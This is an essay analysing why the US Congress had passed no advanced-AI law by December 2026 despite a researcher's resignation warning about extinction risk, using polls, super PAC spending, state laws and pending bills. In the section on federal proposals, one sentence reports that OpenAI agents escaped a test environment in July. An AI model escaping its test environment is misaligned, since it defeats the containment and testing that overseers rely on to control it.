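In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and his departure attracted enormous attention. A senior colleague agreed with him, and the heads of leading AI companies asked governments to step in. Eight weeks later, Americans elected a new Congress. If politicians had failed to act only because few people had heard insiders describe the danger, these events should have made a difference. By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence and three milder measures to regulate the most advanced AI, but none of the four had become law.

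### From a resignation to a bill

Coxon announced his resignation on X on the evening of 8 September. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026). A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so the number of people who read it will be much lower.

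Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, although he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

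Hubinger's figure is much higher than most forecasts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI a 2 percent chance of killing even a tenth of humanity by 2050. But his figure is not unusual among AI safety specialists, so it added little to what was known about their views. It was news because a senior employee stated it publicly while his company was preparing to sell shares.

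On 3 September, before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for a ban on superintelligence, as Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*. They were responding to a string of cyberattacks that used AI, and Casar complained that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Coxon's resignation therefore did not prompt their bill, but it probably drew more attention to the bill when they unveiled it on 23 September.

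Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Companies would have to pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then need federal approval to deploy them. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

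Both parts of the definition would be hard to apply. AI already outperforms people at many mental tasks, so a regulator would have to decide how many of these tasks a system must do better than people to count as exceeding human ability. The regulator would also have to judge from indirect evidence whether a system could destroy humanity, because a direct test would risk the disaster itself.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course. As the bill came out, chief executives were making broader appeals for the United Nations to act, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Cappelletti names Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, among the industry leaders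 whose calls for more government oversight President Trump resisted.

Some leaders of AI companies were asking for rules and the president was refusing, whereas in most fights over regulation politicians press for rules and companies resist them. The leaders' appeals are weak evidence of what their companies would accept, because a chief executive who asks for oversight in general can still oppose any particular law.

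### Where AI ranked for voters

The warnings drew attention to AI, and in late September 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about human survival. That concern can influence an election only if AI matters to voters when they weigh it against other issues.

In July 2026, before the warnings, Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about, and let them answer in their own words. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, report that 29 percent named an economic issue. They list every answer that at least 4 percent of voters gave, and AI is not on the list.

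Pew polled voters again from 28 September to 4 October, this time asking how important various issues were to their vote. Among registered voters, 84 percent said the economy was very important, according to *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026). The other leading issues in its summary were the future of democracy (73 percent), health care (68 percent), education (62 percent), immigration (59 percent) and foreign policy (57 percent).

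Gallup's October poll ranked issues in a similar order. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported on 29 October that the economy, health care and the war with Iran came first. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, apparently drawing on the same poll, reported that 50 percent of registered voters called the economy "extremely important" and the same share said so of health care. Gallup also found that 30 percent called the construction of data centres extremely important, but that question covers electricity bills and noise as much as AI itself, so it doesn't measure concern about extinction.

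The Associated Press and NORC did offer AI as a choice in their poll. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 35 percent called it one of the most important issues in their vote. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters in the same poll wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress.

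| Poll, 2026 | What the question asked | Leading answers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 6–12 July | The one issue candidates should discuss, in voters' own words | Economy 29%, government ethics and reform 9%, immigration 7% | Under 4% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Issues "extremely important" to the vote | Economy 50%, health care 50%, Iran 47% | Data-centre construction 30% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Most important issues in the vote | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% | 35% |
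| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | High priorities for the next Congress | Cost of living about 80%, ending the Iran war about 70% | New AI laws about 40% |

The two polls asked different kinds of questions, so the jump from under 4 percent in July to 35 percent in October doesn't show that the warnings made AI a major issue. Pew's respondents had to think of AI themselves and could give only one answer, while AP-NORC's could pick several issues. The shares for the five issues in the table's AP-NORC vote question add up to 337 percent, so respondents picked more than three of them on average. A voter could pick the economy, the cost of living, health care and AI, but base their vote only on the first three.

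The Argument's poll in May and June limited voters to their two most important issues, and only 6 percent chose AI. Nobody seems to have repeated that question since the September warnings, so their effect on how voters rank AI is unknown. AP-NORC asked about AI as a whole, so some of the 35 percent will have been thinking of jobs, deepfakes or data centres. The share who voted with extinction in mind was therefore smaller, perhaps much smaller.

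Congressional staff seem to have judged voters accurately. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Ninety-three percent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent chose AI or data centres. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers. Hardly any votes depended on AI at that point, so Congress had not overlooked a demand that was already deciding them.

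By October, though, as many voters wanted Congress to give high priority to AI laws as wanted it to investigate the Trump administration. About half as many wanted it to support the president's agenda.

### What Congress and the states have done

The Sanders–Casar bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. By 4 December, Congress also had before it three proposals that were more moderate. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, set tests for advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

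California, New York and Illinois had already passed AI laws. The Paypers, a trade publication, summarises all three in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in more detail in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Distinctive terms |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed | No binding federal safety standards |
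| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for unintended harm to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
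| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The federal proposals would go much further than the state laws, because a power to block a model could prevent a catastrophe, while a duty to report an incident applies only after something has gone wrong. But a rule that required approval only for release would come too late if a system did harm while its developer was still testing it. Such a rule would not have covered the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July.

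The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted, because it would put officials inside the companies and could limit the speed of progress. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it on 4 December, they would not have begun until June 2028. Someone who expects AI to automate most of its own development before then would consider that very late.

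The state laws mostly require companies to publish their safety practices and report safety incidents. The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Still, the laws give regulators and the public information they would not otherwise have. All three states passed their laws before Coxon resigned, when very few voters counted AI among their main concerns.

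### What the election money bought

Companies and investors spent heavily to influence who would write federal AI rules. Most of this money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

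Two networks with opposite aims dominated the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money did not go towards elections.

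The largest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks could therefore claim some success. Leading the Future had shown that a politician who wrote an AI law could face millions of dollars of hostile advertising, but it had not replaced a supporter of regulation with an opponent. Public First had lost despite spending nearly twice as much as its rival, so money alone did not decide the race.

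Sledge calculates that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42 percent of it on Bores. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He suggests that they held back because the public had turned against AI. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, where money cannot change the result but may buy goodwill.

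The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Stan reports that super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the election results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, and Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

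A widely quoted total makes the industry's defeat look bigger than it was. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race. The AI groups' spending in the nine defeats, including some from the primaries, comes to about:

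4.1 + 1.0 + 0.96 + 0.81 + 0.17 + 0.08 ≈ $7.1 million

Nearly $1 million of this came from Public First, which had backed a losing Republican in Alabama, so the AI safety side also had a defeat. In Colorado, by contrast, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who then lost his seat.

These results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI policy. Shortly before the election, Pew found that 30 percent of Americans approved of Trump and that Democrats led by eight points among registered voters. Most money spent on Republicans in close races was therefore likely to be wasted, whatever AI policy its donors wanted. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI camp lost.

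Data centres had a clearer effect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, and that anger about them helped Democrats win control of Congress. In Pew's October poll, 61 percent of voters disliked officials who supported building data centres nearby, and 8 percent liked such officials. A politician can lose an election over supporting a data centre, but nobody has shown that any candidate lost in 2026 for doing too little about extinction risk.

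### Why broad support has not produced a federal law

Elected officials have limited time and most reason to spend it on issues that decide votes. A majority can want a law without rewarding the politicians who pass it. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business has most influence over subjects that voters pay little attention to. AI fits this description quite well, because large majorities want safety standards but put prices and health care first when they have to choose.

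Politicians have responded to data centres, the part of AI that voters care about most, which supports the view that low salience limits action. But low salience does not prevent all action, since California, New York and Illinois have passed laws. Perhaps a few committed legislators can pass a law that costs companies little when the public is paying little attention, but need strong public pressure to pass one that would delay products worth billions. That would explain why disclosure rules came first and why the power to block a model is still a proposal.

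Organised interests are another possible obstacle. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups, because each member of a large group can leave the work to others. An investor in AI has a reason to pay for a campaign. Everyone has a stake in avoiding extinction, but one person's donation would hardly change the odds, so most people give nothing.

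In 2026, however, both sides had organised money, and the AI industry was divided. Public First outspent its opponents in the most expensive race, partly because one AI company favoured tighter rules. The election results do not suggest that the industry's money could decide who won seats in Congress.

Money could still have held back regulation by frightening politicians. Sledge describes AI super PACs as copying the crypto industry, which used a huge fund to punish candidates who supported rules it opposed. A threat like this works best when nobody has to carry it out, so its strongest effect would be bills that legislators never wrote, which wouldn't show up in election results. Those results can still weaken the threat, though, and Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it had at launch. If fear of its money was a major cause of inaction,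 we should see more members of Congress support regulation in 2027.

Rivalry with China gives even politicians who believe the warnings a reason not to act, since a US law cannot bind a Chinese developer. This is a serious objection to the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. The chief executives at least addressed their appeal to the United Nations, where both countries have a seat.

Competition with China is a weaker objection to testing models or reporting incidents than to a pause, because these measures take much less time. Voters do not seem to be holding Congress back on these grounds either, since Americans rated human control of AI well above competition with China in AP-NORC's September poll. Rivalry can therefore explain why Congress has not stopped AI development, but not why it has passed none of the milder measures.

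The parties have also had little to gain from AI. A party benefits from talking about an issue when voters trust it more than its opponents to deal with that issue. In Pew's July poll, 22 percent of Americans agreed with Democrats on AI policy, 23 percent with Republicans and 51 percent with neither. On each of the other eleven issues, at most 33 percent agreed with neither. When AP-NORC asked in September which party people trusted to do a better job on AI, 39 percent said neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew asked about agreement and AP-NORC about trust, so the lower figure in September is not evidence of a change.

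An even split between the parties cannot be the whole problem, because they were just as close on the economy, which both talk about constantly. Unlike on the economy, half the public could not name a party whose policy on AI they agreed with, perhaps because neither party had a clear one. Casar said earlier in the year that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI.

Investigations of the Trump administration had about as much support among voters as AI laws did, but that support was concentrated among Democrats. About six in ten Democratic voters wanted investigations to be one of Congress's highest priorities, and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised extensive oversight. Party leaders have a good reason to take up a demand that is concentrated in their own party. Support for controlling AI is spread across both parties, which should make it easier to pass a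 law but gives neither party a special reason to try.

Neither party has claimed the issue, so the first to do so could benefit. Democrats may have more to gain, because 76 percent of them think AI is developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. If Democrats claim it, the issue might get more attention but lose Republican support. YouGov's September poll found greater concern among liberals, which suggests that a partisan divide is already forming among voters.

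The president's opposition may matter more than any of these factors. Trump resisted new oversight, and his party controlled both houses of Congress throughout the autumn. Republican legislators who wanted a law would have had to defy him over an issue that few of their voters put first. Only 31 percent of adults approved of how he was handling AI, but that was close to his overall approval rating, so many of them may have been expressing their general opinion of him. If so, his position on AI lost him little additional support, and he had no strong electoral reason to change it.

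### Whether three months is a fair test

Coxon's resignation came 87 days before 4 December, and members of Congress were campaigning for much of that time. Few bills of any kind become law that quickly. Someone who thinks Congress is slow on everything would say that the lack of a law is not evidence of how seriously its members take the risk of extinction.

Past emergencies give this view some support. After the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, Congress took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of financial regulation in response to that year's crisis. After the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, Congress took nearly eight months to pass new accounting rules. By those standards, a law on advanced AI would not be late until 2027 or 2028.

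But Congress can act quickly. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly extended the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Each of the three laws followed a disaster, as did most of the blame and public anger that pushed it through. AI has caused security breaches but nothing comparable to those disasters. If Congress generally needs a disaster before it will act quickly, that is a particular problem for extinction risk, because nobody would be left to pass a law afterwards.

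Lack of time is also a better excuse for limited action in the autumn than in the years before it. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in May 2023. More than three years later, Cappelletti wrote that Congress had done little to rein in the industry. Three state legislatures passed laws in that time, though these were more modest than the current federal proposals.

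The next Congress will be a better test. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by early January 2027, and even a Democratic majority may not be able to turn one into law. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two thirds of each house. A vote in the House of Representatives would therefore be better evidence of Democrats' priorities than the lack of a signed law, since their leaders can hold one without the president's agreement.
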